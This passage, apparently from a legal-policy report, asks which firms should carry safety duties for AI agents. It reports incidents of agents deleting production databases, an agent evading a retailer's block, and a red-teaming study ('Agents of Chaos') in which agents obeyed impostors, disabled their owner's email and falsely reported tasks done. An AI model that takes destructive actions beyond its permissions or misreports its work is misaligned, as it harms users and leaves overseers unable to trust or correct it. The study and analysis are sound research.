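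A similar dispute would probably follow the conveyor accident if the law allowed only one duty holder. All of these criticisms could be right. Under Australia's rules on concurrent duties, neither Crane's mistake nor Railway's would excuse the other if the risk had been to health and safety. Railway's correction also shows that an outside firm, or at least a host, may be able to take the simplest precaution, since a delay on deletions works whichever model or tool sends the command. The contractor in the conveyor case is in a similar position, because its job system could keep a lock in place until the technician confirmed that the work was finished.

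In another case, the user accepted the blame. Early in 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent deleted the infrastructure of his course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff restored the database in about a day. Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent. He turned on deletion protection and decided to review the agent's plans and run destructive commands himself.

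His precautions took little effort and, unlike a delay on a single command, covered everything the agent might try to delete. But he adopted them after the harm was done. Anthropic, as both developer and configurer, could have learned from its first few customers that such precautions were needed and told the rest, or made it harder to approve deletion commands by accident.

All three owners recovered their data. That was partly luck, since Lemkin believed at first that his data was gone and Crane spent a weekend trying to rebuild bookings from other records. Restoring a backup can't undo an injury such as a crushed arm, so a safety lock needs stronger protection than a database does.

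### Amazon and Perplexity

The contractor in the conveyor case gave the agent an account, but an agent may also enter an outside firm's systems without the firm's permission. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns this issue. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Customers authorise the agent to use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon has not agreed to this.

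*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the dispute between the two companies became public in November 2025. Amazon argued that Perplexity was breaking computer-hacking laws by sending its agent into customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. It also alleged that when it tried to block the agent, Perplexity released an update that got past the block.

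In March, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user is the one accessing the site (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

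Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Comet may keep shopping at Amazon for its users. The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, not the whole lawsuit.

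Applied to the conveyor case, the court's reasoning would mean that the warehouse operator, not the software house, entered the contractor's job system. That fits the argument that the duty belongs to the firm the agent acts for. But the court was interpreting the word "access" in hacking laws, and the person who accesses a system need not be the only one with a duty to make that access safe. Perplexity decides what its agent can do on a shopping site and can quickly change it for every user, which no individual shopper can do.

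The ruling may also leave outside firms with less control than safety law would call for. Rijo writes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That is a broad conclusion from a decision on a temporary ban, and these firms may still have claims under contract law. If Rijo is right, a firm in Amazon's position would have to rely on technical barriers and on the agent's supplier respecting them. The contractor has more control because it can close or narrow the agent's account without going to court.

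### *Agents of Chaos*

Most public incidents are reported by people with something to defend, a problem that an experiment partly avoids. For *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues set up several AI agents with email accounts, a chat server, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them misbehave.

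Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and carried out destructive commands. One accepted an impostor as its owner. Two agents kept a pointless conversation going for more than a week, using up computing resources. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

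In the case most relevant to responsibility, someone other than the agent's owner told the agent a secret and asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it disabled its own email setup and reported that the secret was safe, although the message was still on the email provider's server. The owner lost a working email system because of a request they knew nothing about.

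Shapira and colleagues consider five parties who might be at fault for this: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the software framework that gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. They do not choose one, and they treat responsibility as a central unsolved problem for agents of this kind. They also point out that the agents had no reliable way to tell whose interests they were supposed to serve.

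Under safety law, the narrower question would be what each of these people or firms could reasonably have done beforehand. The owner could have restricted whose requests the agent acted on. The framework's developers could have made the restriction a default. The model's developer could have trained it to check with the owner before disabling anything. It is harder to say what the person who made the request could have done, because someone who asks for an email to be deleted would not expect the agent to take its own email offline.

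Going by the experiment, the conveyor accident could also happen if one of the contractor's office staff emailed the agent to ask it to close an old job and the agent closed the wrong one. The contractor would then have helped to cause the accident without configuring anything. The operator and the software house could guard against this by having the agent ignore emailed requests to close jobs, but only if they realised that it might treat an email from anyone as an order.

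In this experiment, the researchers were looking for failures and gave the agents unusually wide powers. The eleven cases show that such failures happen, but not how often they would happen in a business. The researchers also ran the whole setup themselves, so they could not observe how separate companies behave when each hopes that another will deal with a problem.

### What a handful of public incidents cannot show

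These cases reached the public because the damage was striking, an outsider noticed, or a company chose to disclose them. They are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. The California attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and only a few of those incidents are public in any detail. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

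The rate of such incidents also can't be calculated. A useful rate would divide the number of harmful actions by the number of times an agent had the chance to take one, and nobody has published the number of chances. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is weak evidence that such incidents are extremely rare, because most of those transcripts probably came from settings where the model could not have reached anything important, and the search may have missed some cases.

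Successful precautions leave even less evidence, because no journalist writes about a software house that removes a dangerous permission when nothing then happens. The public record therefore contains many examples of permissions that were too wide and hardly any that were narrow enough. It can show that a particular firm could have prevented a loss, but not which firm's precautions work best across thousands of businesses.

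Hindsight also makes the precautions look more obvious. Staff at OpenAI presumably see many alerts that turn out not to matter, and Crane had no particular reason to search his files for an old credential that week. If we judge each firm by what it knew at the time, the case against OpenAI gets stronger with each warning it received, whereas PocketOS may have received none.

The most useful evidence in the record is about timing. OpenAI had weeks to stop its agents, so the power to switch them off was valuable, but nobody used it. PocketOS had nine seconds, which was too short for anyone to notice and intervene, however clearly the law had named them as the duty holder. A conveyor also restarts in seconds, so the firms that can limit the agent's permissions beforehand matter much more than the firm that can halt it afterwards.

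In the table, the firm that created the risk is roughly what OSHA calls a creating employer, although OSHA's policy would not apply to these incidents.

| Incident | Who created the risk | Who set the permissions | Who could halt the agent | Who noticed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, with flaws in JFrog's and Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the connection a week after the break-in ended |
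| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it |
| Tests connected to the internet by mistake | Anthropic and its partner | Anthropic and its partner | Anthropic, and perhaps its partner | Anthropic, when it searched its records |
| Replit deletion | Replit | Replit | Replit or Lemkin, if either had been watching | Lemkin, soon afterwards |
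| PocketOS deletion | PocketOS, Cursor and Railway | PocketOS, through a credential that Railway had made too powerful | Nobody, in nine seconds | PocketOS, soon afterwards |
| DataTalks.Club deletion | Grigorev and Anthropic | Grigorev | Grigorev | Grigorev, soon afterwards |
| Comet on Amazon | Perplexity, on Amazon's account | Perplexity and the shopper | Perplexity or the shopper; Amazon only by technical means | Amazon, before it sued |

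## Whether contracts move responsibility, and where people put blame

Before an agent can clear a lock or delete a database, someone has usually accepted a supplier's terms of service, which tend to make the customer responsible for the consequences. The supplier may think these terms pass its safety duty to the customer. After an accident, jurors and customers may blame someone other than the firm that had control.

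### What suppliers require of their customers

The best evidence on contract terms comes from coding tools. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine of these tools. Treude started from a survey of 90 systems, checked it against industry lists and kept tools whose terms were public in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents separately, sorted the clauses by subject and discussed disagreements. All nine tools' terms give the customer rights in the output and require the customer to make sure that it is correct and lawful.

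Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared such terms with what the products do. They archived 121 items, including the documentation of four coding agents, the controls on the platforms where those agents work, and 18 policy documents from seven companies. They chose the first 71 items by judgement. After an objection that they had searched some suppliers much harder than others, they added 50 more by applying one rule to all four. They divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to putting finished code into use. For each step they recorded who could act, who did act, who had to check, who bore the consequences and what record remained. A second person recoded part of the material without seeing their answers and disagreed on two of 25 decisions.

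The two studies give these terms for four large suppliers. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses.

| Supplier | What the customer must do | Limits and indemnities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Confirm accuracy independently before relying on outputs or actions | Anthropic's total liability is capped at what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI | Evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate | OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers for some claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored safety features |
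| Cursor | Evaluate suggestions and bear all the risks of using them | The customer indemnifies Cursor for claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of law or content it submitted |
| GitHub (individual terms) | Review, test and validate output before use | The customer's indemnity extends to claims about output it builds into products |

These terms bind only the firms that accept them. The technician in the conveyor case did not accept them, so a $100 cap would not limit a claim for a crushed arm. English law also stops a business from using a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

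An indemnity can still change who pays in the end. Suppose the contractor wins £400,000 from the software house for its deleted records, and the warehouse operator has promised to indemnify the software house. The operator would then have to reimburse the software house, but if the operator were insolvent, the software house would bear the loss.

None of this transfers the safety duty. Under *Octel*, an employer cannot delegate its section 3 duty, and Australia's model Act voids contract terms meant to transfer a safety duty. An inspector could therefore order the software house to remove the lock permission even if every customer had accepted full responsibility for safety.

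### Checks that leave no record

A programmer can at least read an agent's code before accepting it, so the duty to check can be fulfilled. But Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that would record whether the customer had read the code. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they looked at. GitHub also holds back automated workflows on an agent's code until a person clicks a button, but that person can click it without reading the code.

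Cursor's terms, last updated on 13 August 2026, make the customer responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions. Cursor also sells a feature that evaluates changes and approves those below a risk level the customer has set. The customer remains responsible for these evaluations, even though Cursor's software performs them. In the record, its approvals look much the same as a person's.

Many of the stronger controls are also optional. Of the 18 checking mechanisms in Farrag and Saber's main comparison, 15 stop the work until the check happens, but customers can switch off, bypass or decline to switch on 13 of those. Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting for nine of the 15 because they found no full statement of it in the documentation. A customer may therefore accept a duty to check without knowing which checks are running.

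The missing record matters more under British safety law than in an ordinary contract dispute, because the firm has to prove that it did enough. An operator that had checked each of the agent's requests, but could show only a list of clicks, would have trouble proving it. GitHub keeps the record of who approved a change for 180 days, but a safety prosecution can take years. The accident in *EGS* happened in 2006 and the appeal in 2009.

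The finding that no such record exists needs some caution, because later readers refuted five of Farrag and Saber's eight other claims that something was missing from the documentation. Farrag and Saber also studied what suppliers publish, not what customers do, and a careful customer can keep its own records.

### A written promise to take specific steps

British safety law lets a supplier pass on part of its duty. Under section 6(8) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, if a customer promises in writing to take steps that are enough to make an article safe, the supplier's own duty to provide a safe article is reduced to whatever extent is reasonable.

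The rule suits a machine that leaves the factory unfinished. A manufacturer might supply a press without a guard because the buyer has promised in writing to fit a particular guard before anyone uses it. The buyer knows the workshop and can choose a guard that is right for the job.

If an agent counted as an article, the software house could ask the warehouse operator for a similar promise. The operator might promise to give the agent only accounts that cannot release locks, and to have technicians release every lock in person. Those steps are specific and would have prevented the accident. A promise to "evaluate all suggestions" would probably be too vague.

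Even a good undertaking does not remove the supplier's separate duty to give customers safety information, or its duty under section 3 to conduct its own business safely. If the software house could see that the agent was still releasing locks, it could not safely rely on the signed undertaking and ignore the problem.

The weakness of section 6(8) is that it bases the supplier's relief on the terms of the customer's promise without expressly requiring the customer to keep it. The supplier's duty may therefore be reduced when the operator signs, even though the technician is no safer unless the operator then changes the account.

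### The financial rule on outsourcing

Financial regulation instead assumes that the customer stays responsible and needs enough power over its supplier to meet that responsibility. Under *SYSC 8 Outsourcing*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, a regulated firm that outsources a critical or important function "remains fully responsible" for its regulatory obligations. Its senior managers cannot delegate their responsibility to the supplier either.

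Reed and colleagues described the rule's requirements on disclosure, cooperation and access. The full text goes further. For a critical function, most banks and investment firms must:

- keep enough expertise of their own to supervise the supplier
- have methods for assessing the supplier's performance and review it continually
- be able to end the arrangement at once when their clients' interests require it
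- have a written agreement that sets out each side's rights and bars the supplier from subcontracting without written consent.

With similar rights, the warehouse operator could have asked the software house for the model's error record, learned of an update in advance and refused a change of laboratory. If the software house would not agree to those rights, the operator could not use the software house's agent near the conveyors. A supplier with an unsafe agent would then lose the sale, whereas under section 6(8) it can make the sale by getting a signature.

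A small warehouse could not win these terms from a large laboratory alone. An industry-wide rule changes the bargaining because every customer makes the same demand of the supplier. Google Cloud (2023) published a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to SYSC 8 to show how its contracts and services comply. For monitoring, the guide refers customers to the service's own tools, so they still rely partly on information from the supplier they are monitoring.

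Physical inspection has been harder to arrange. According to Herbert Smith Freehills, firms responding to an FCA consultation on cloud services thought visits to data centres could be impractical and a security risk. The FCA replied that "business premises" was a broad term that might include head offices. An operator would learn very little about an AI model by visiting a data centre or a head office. Test results and a log of changes would be more useful.

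The rule also excludes "standardised services", such as price feeds, from the critical functions. A laboratory that sells the same model to everyone on the same terms might argue that the model is a standardised service. A safety version of the rule should omit that exclusion, because a fault in a standard model can affect a thousand warehouses at once.

### How mock jurors reassigned the AI's fault

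Contracts cannot settle how a jury divides the fault when an injured person sues. Jurors may want to blame the agent, which has no money and cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes.

They recruited 199 people in the United States through an online research platform. Each person judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

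- a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping
- a man with kidney disease followed a friend's weight-loss plan, which was partly AI-generated
- an AI system leaked an author's unpublished novel
- an AI system deleted a shop's data from a shared server.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. In the second phase, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

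About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so more often when the company had helped cause the harm. The rates were about 40% of judgments on the leaked novel and 37% on the deleted data, compared with 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet.

One juror's answers about the leaked novel show how the share of fault assigned to the AI can change. The author had emailed his manuscript as an ordinary file to an editor friend, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The company behind the system trained it on the upload, and other users later extracted long passages. The juror first gave the AI 15% of the fault.

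| | Author (victim) | Company | Friend (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took all the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The second row adds the AI's 15 points to the company's 40. The third row divides each person's or firm's original share by 85%, the total not assigned to the AI, so the company's 40 becomes 47.1. The juror instead lowered the company's share by 10 points, despite having learned nothing new about its conduct, and raised the author's by 15 and the friend's by 10.

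In most American states, an author who is 25% at fault could claim $75,000 of the $100,000. If the company had taken the AI's whole share of the fault, the author could have claimed $90,000. The gap is wider if the friend has no money and each defendant pays only its own share. The author would then receive $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had taken the AI's share.

Two other jurors started from the same figures. One gave the AI's entire share to the company, and the other raised all three shares in proportion.

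Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when part of the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. Their estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Among judgments that had blamed the AI, blame leaked in 71 of 97 (73%) if the baseline is that the company takes on all of the AI's fault, but in 26 of 95 (27%) if the baseline is that each remaining party's share grows proportionally. The lower figure is better evidence of a shift in blame, because the higher one counts jurors as leaking blame even when they kept everyone's relative fault the same. The higher figure also depends on the assumption that the company should answer for all of the AI's fault, which is disputed.

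The experiment had no comparison group of jurors who answered a second time with the AI still available to blame, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds. All the jurors had a university degree, and they read short written accounts alone, without hearing from lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

The deleted-data case is close to the second version of the conveyor case. A shop owner shared a server with a restaurant owner, who gave an AI system the password and asked it to fix a slow website. The AI deleted the shop's records to free up space. In the second phase, jurors assigned an average of 41% of the fault to the shop owner, who had set up the server and ignored two emails about backups. The researchers had written the case to suggest a victim's share of about half, so the figure would not apply to cases with different facts. But a contractor that let an outside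 agent's account delete its records could face similar questions about its own fault. A 41% finding would reduce its £400,000 claim by about £165,000. In England a judge would normally decide the split.

In a third phase, some jurors learned of rules under which a few points of fault can decide who pays everything. Only 10 of their 258 judgments changed enough to trigger or avoid such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only ordinary rules. One juror raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which the company could also have to pay the friend's share. The juror explained the change by assuming that the company had led the friend to think the manuscript would be safe, which was not part of the case.

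Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 judgments where it shifted only to the victim, because the victim's share of the blame would reduce the award itself.

The experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between the laboratory and the software house, because one company had both built and deployed each AI system. Nguyen and colleagues expect separate companies to settle that by contract. This is realistic for two large companies with lawyers, but a ten-person software house is more likely to accept the laboratory's standard terms, including whatever they make it pay.

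### The nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, to explain how a person with little control can be blamed. Its cases include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In EPIC's summary of Elish's argument, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

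The mock jurors' judgments only partly fit Elish's concept. On the stricter measure, blame shifted to the AI's user in 16 judgments and to the victim in 13. The victims were not operating the AI, so the concept does not cover many of the people who might take the blame.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) gives a closer view of the operator's position through interviews with 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work: six doctors, five bank staff and five people whose work an AI system scheduled or steered.

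The bank staff came closest to being a crumple zone. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the staff had to explain its decisions to customers. "So even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker told the researchers. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations and could not explain why one was approved and the other refused. Two branch managers had seen the system refuse people whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but they had few ways to record the exception or change the result.

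The doctors, by contrast, could reject the AI's suggestion and made the final decision themselves, so holding them responsible was much fairer. In the third group, workers could depart from the AI's recommendation but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the mismatch that arises when workers answer for outcomes that the AI system decides. Elish argues that organisations put people in this position and that those people end up taking the blame. Lee and colleagues' interviews support the first claim more strongly than the second. The bankers described awkward conversations, not dismissals or lawsuits, and the researchers did not interview customers. The participants in each role also came almost entirely from one industry, so banking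 itself may explain some of what the bankers said.

In the conveyor case, the maintenance supervisor who would carry out the £30,000 approval step is at risk of becoming a crumple zone. Suppose, as before, that the agent wrongly treats one repair in 1,000 as finished and the warehouse has 400 repairs a year. The supervisor would see one bad request every two and a half years, among about 1,000 sound ones. Refusing a request would keep a conveyor idle and, unlike approving it, would need an explanation. If the supervisor approves the bad request, the log will show their name and perhaps nothing about what the agent had told them. Section 7 of the 1974 Act also requires employees to take reasonable care of other people, so prosecutors could charge the supervisor personally.

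Firms that use agents still want human checks. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and drew on a survey of 370 executives. One specialist said that if an agent will change settings on machinery, "there has to be a human validation". Others doubted that a firm could watch every agent it runs. In the survey, 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break a policy as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and so has a commercial interest in these findings.

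Blocking the agent's account from releasing the conveyor's locks would protect the supervisor as well as the technician, because the supervisor would have nothing to approve. If the operator keeps the approval step, it should require the supervisor to speak to the technician before each release and record the answer. This would give the supervisor a real chance of catching the mistake and evidence of having tried.

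## Which harms safety duties reach, and whether enforcement works

All five answers use the idea of a duty from safety law but differ on which firm should hold it. Some lawyers and politicians would rather let people harmed by an agent sue for damages, and rely on the cost of losing to make firms careful.

The choice depends partly on which harms each kind of law covers, since safety law covers the technician's injury but not the contractor's £400,000 loss. It also depends on whether inspectors and prosecutors prevent injuries.

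### No right to sue for breach of a general duty

If a court convicted the warehouse operator and the software house under section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the technician still could not sue either of them for breaching that section. Under section 47, a breach of the general duties in sections 2 to 7 gives nobody a right to damages. Section 47 does not affect other legal claims, so the technician would have to sue for negligence.

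Section 47 denies civil claimants a powerful advantage that prosecutors have. In a prosecution, the firm has to prove that it did enough. If victims could sue on the same terms, they would only need to show that the firm had exposed them to a real risk and that they had been hurt as a result.

Parliament narrowed civil claims further in 2013. Before then, a worker could usually sue over a breach of detailed safety regulations unless the regulations ruled it out. Now a worker can sue over such a breach only if the regulations allow it, so the technician probably could not sue over a breach of the 1999 regulation that requires employers who share a workplace to cooperate.

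A conviction would still help the technician. A civil court would accept it as evidence that the firm had committed the offence, and the firm would have to prove otherwise. The criminal court could also order the firm to pay compensation, though it would be unlikely to work out the lifetime cost of a crushed arm.

### What an injured technician would have to prove

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement titled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement does not bind judges, but an English court relied on the Taskforce's earlier statement about cryptocurrency. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce sees little need for a special liability regime for AI.

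The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms, and negligence to cover most of the rest. The technician has no contract with the operator, the software house or the laboratory. To win in negligence, the technician would have to show that one of them owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of injury.

A claim against the software house is more promising than one against the other supplier. *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Issuing updates to deal with such risks makes a duty more likely. A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being sued for leaving a known fault in place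 will probably outweigh this disincentive to issue updates.

The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty if the harm came from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. It compares such a developer to a knife manufacturer that knows some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misusing an AI model could do far more damage than misusing a knife. Neither argument helps the technician much, since nobody misused the agent. The technician's lawyers would have to describe the agent's fault broadly, as a tendency to treat unfinished tasks as finished.

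The technician's easiest claim is probably against the contractor, even though the contractor configured nothing. An employer has a duty to provide a safe system of work, and it remains liable if it delegates that duty to someone who performs it carelessly. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expanded its treatment of these "non-delegable" duties in the final statement. In one example, a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

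The contractor's system of work relied on a software lock that an outside account could clear, which looks unsafe whatever the agent did. British employers must carry insurance for injuries to their staff, so there should be money to pay the claim. But the contractor pays first, even though it chose none of the agent's settings. Unless its insurer recovers some of the money from the operator or the software house, the claim gives those firms little reason to change the agent.

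### Deleted records and financial loss

The contractor would have more trouble with its own claim over the deleted records, because English negligence law restricts claims for financial loss much more than claims for physical damage.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) allowed a steel factory to recover only some of the profit it lost in a power cut. Workmen digging up a road had carelessly cut the factory's power cable. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 of profit it lost by being unable to melt more metal until the power came back, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

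English courts have not clearly settled whether wiping a database counts as damage to the computer that stores it. If it does, the contractor might recover the cost of restoring the records and some of the cost of the disruption. If it does not, the whole £400,000 is a financial loss, and the contractor would usually need to show that the defendant had assumed responsibility for protecting it from that loss.

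The contractor's best chance is its contract with the warehouse operator. A clause making the operator pay for anything its accounts delete would avoid the question.

Hacking laws are unlikely to fill the gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has three offences for damaging a computer. One requires intent to cause damage. The other two cover reckless or accidental damage, but only if the defendant intentionally got into the computer without authorisation. The agent had an account that could delete records, and neither the operator nor the software house meant to delete any.

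Victims can sue under the same Act, but not for negligent software design, which is a fair description of what the software house did. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would be no easier to use, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The technician would be in a much stronger position if the warehouse were in Rotterdam. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if no one proves they were careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and extends the definition of a product to software.

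It also avoids the difficulty British safety law has with hosted models. According to a chart from the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, the products covered include software as a service and AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied on a non-commercial basis. A laboratory that gave its model away this way could therefore escape liability, but a software company that built the model into a paid product would not.

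DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. The software house would therefore be the manufacturer of the agent. The laboratory could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The warehouse operator would not normally count as a manufacturer unless it had substantially modified the agent.

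The technician would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court can consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products connected to the agent, such as the contractor's job system. A software house that sold an agent for conveyor maintenance could hardly argue that a connection to a safety lock was unforeseeable.

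A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the technician shows that the defect or link is likely. That would help the technician a great deal in a dispute over how the model read a completion note. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence.

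Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so it does not help the contractor. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive also limits compensation for lost data to data that nobody uses for professional purposes. The technician could claim for family photographs that an agent deleted, but the contractor could not claim for a deleted maintenance history, even though the history might be worth far more.

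In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies only if the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats standalone software.

### Who has to prove that a firm did enough

Safety law covers a narrower range of losses than these civil claims, but it puts more pressure on the defendant. The House of Lords explained how in *R v Chargot* (2008).

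Shaun Riley died on a farm in Lancashire when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Prosecutors won convictions against the contracting company running the project, one of its directors, and Riley's employer. The defendants appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove exactly what each had done wrong.

The law lords disagreed. Sections 2 and 3 require a firm to achieve the result that people are not exposed to risk. Once prosecutors prove that a firm has not achieved this, section 40 makes the firm prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The firm has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). To convict the director, prosecutors also had to prove his consent, connivance or neglect.

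Section 40 is unusual because it places a burden of proof on a criminal defendant. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), partly because a firm chooses to run a risky business and knows best what precautions it took, and partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. It has carried one since 2009, which makes section 40 harder to defend when the defendant is a person rather than a company.

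The argument about knowledge is even stronger for AI agents, because the software house has the design records and the laboratory has the test results, while an inspector starts without either.

In a negligence claim, the technician would have to overcome any gaps in the evidence. The Taskforce thinks judges could draw inferences against a firm whose failure to keep records had caused the uncertainty. It also points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had breathed asbestos dust at several firms and scientists could not determine which exposure had made them ill. The House of Lords allowed them to claim against firms that had materially increased the risk. A court might be less willing to do so where an ordinary log would have recorded the missing fact.

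### Whether inspections prevent injuries

A strong duty is of little use if enforcing it does not make anyone safer. The effect of enforcement is hard to test because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, often after an accident or a complaint. Comparing those workplaces with uninspected ones could make inspections look useless or even harmful.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator picked some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have picked but did not.

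The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers estimated the saving at about $355,000 per inspection. They found no sign that the inspected firms had lost jobs or sales, had weaker credit ratings or were more likely to close.

This is good evidence that inspections work, and it suggests that liability may not be enough by itself. California employers already had to insure their workers against injury regardless of fault, and many paid higher premiums if their workers made more claims. Inspections reduced injuries even though these firms had a financial reason to prevent them.

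The study is weaker evidence about general duties, because California's inspectors mostly enforce specific standards, such as rules on machine guards, whereas Britain relies more on duties to do what is reasonably practicable. The inspectors also looked at visible hazards. An inspector on the warehouse floor can't see an agent's permission to clear a lock, and would have to know to ask about it.

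However, inspecting a software house could affect many more people. In the earlier example, 50 warehouses together face £500,000 of expected harm a year. If one visit to their supplier cut that by 9.4%, it would save £47,000 a year, or about £6,300 if only one accident in ten were fatal. Nobody has measured the effect of such a visit, and it could be much larger, because removing one permission would eliminate the risk.

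### What Britain's fatal-injury figures can show

Supporters of the British approach often point to the fall in deaths at work since 1974, when 651 employees were killed, according to HSE. HSE (2026) reports 495 worker deaths in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 (0.37 per 100,000 workers) in 2025/26.

The 1974 figure is not directly comparable with the later ones because, before 1981, employers reported only the deaths of employees, which left out the self-employed. The 1974 figure is also well below the 1,000 or so deaths a year that the Robens committee cited, so the two cannot have come from the same count. The figures from 1981 onward are more comparable, and the number of deaths has fallen by about three-quarters since then.

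It is much less clear how much of that fall the general duties caused. Britain now has far fewer miners and factory workers. Farming, forestry and fishing still have a death rate of 8.09 per 100,000 workers, about 22 times the average, so a farmworker who moves to an average job faces a much lower risk even if neither workplace has become safer. Better emergency medicine has probably saved some people too.

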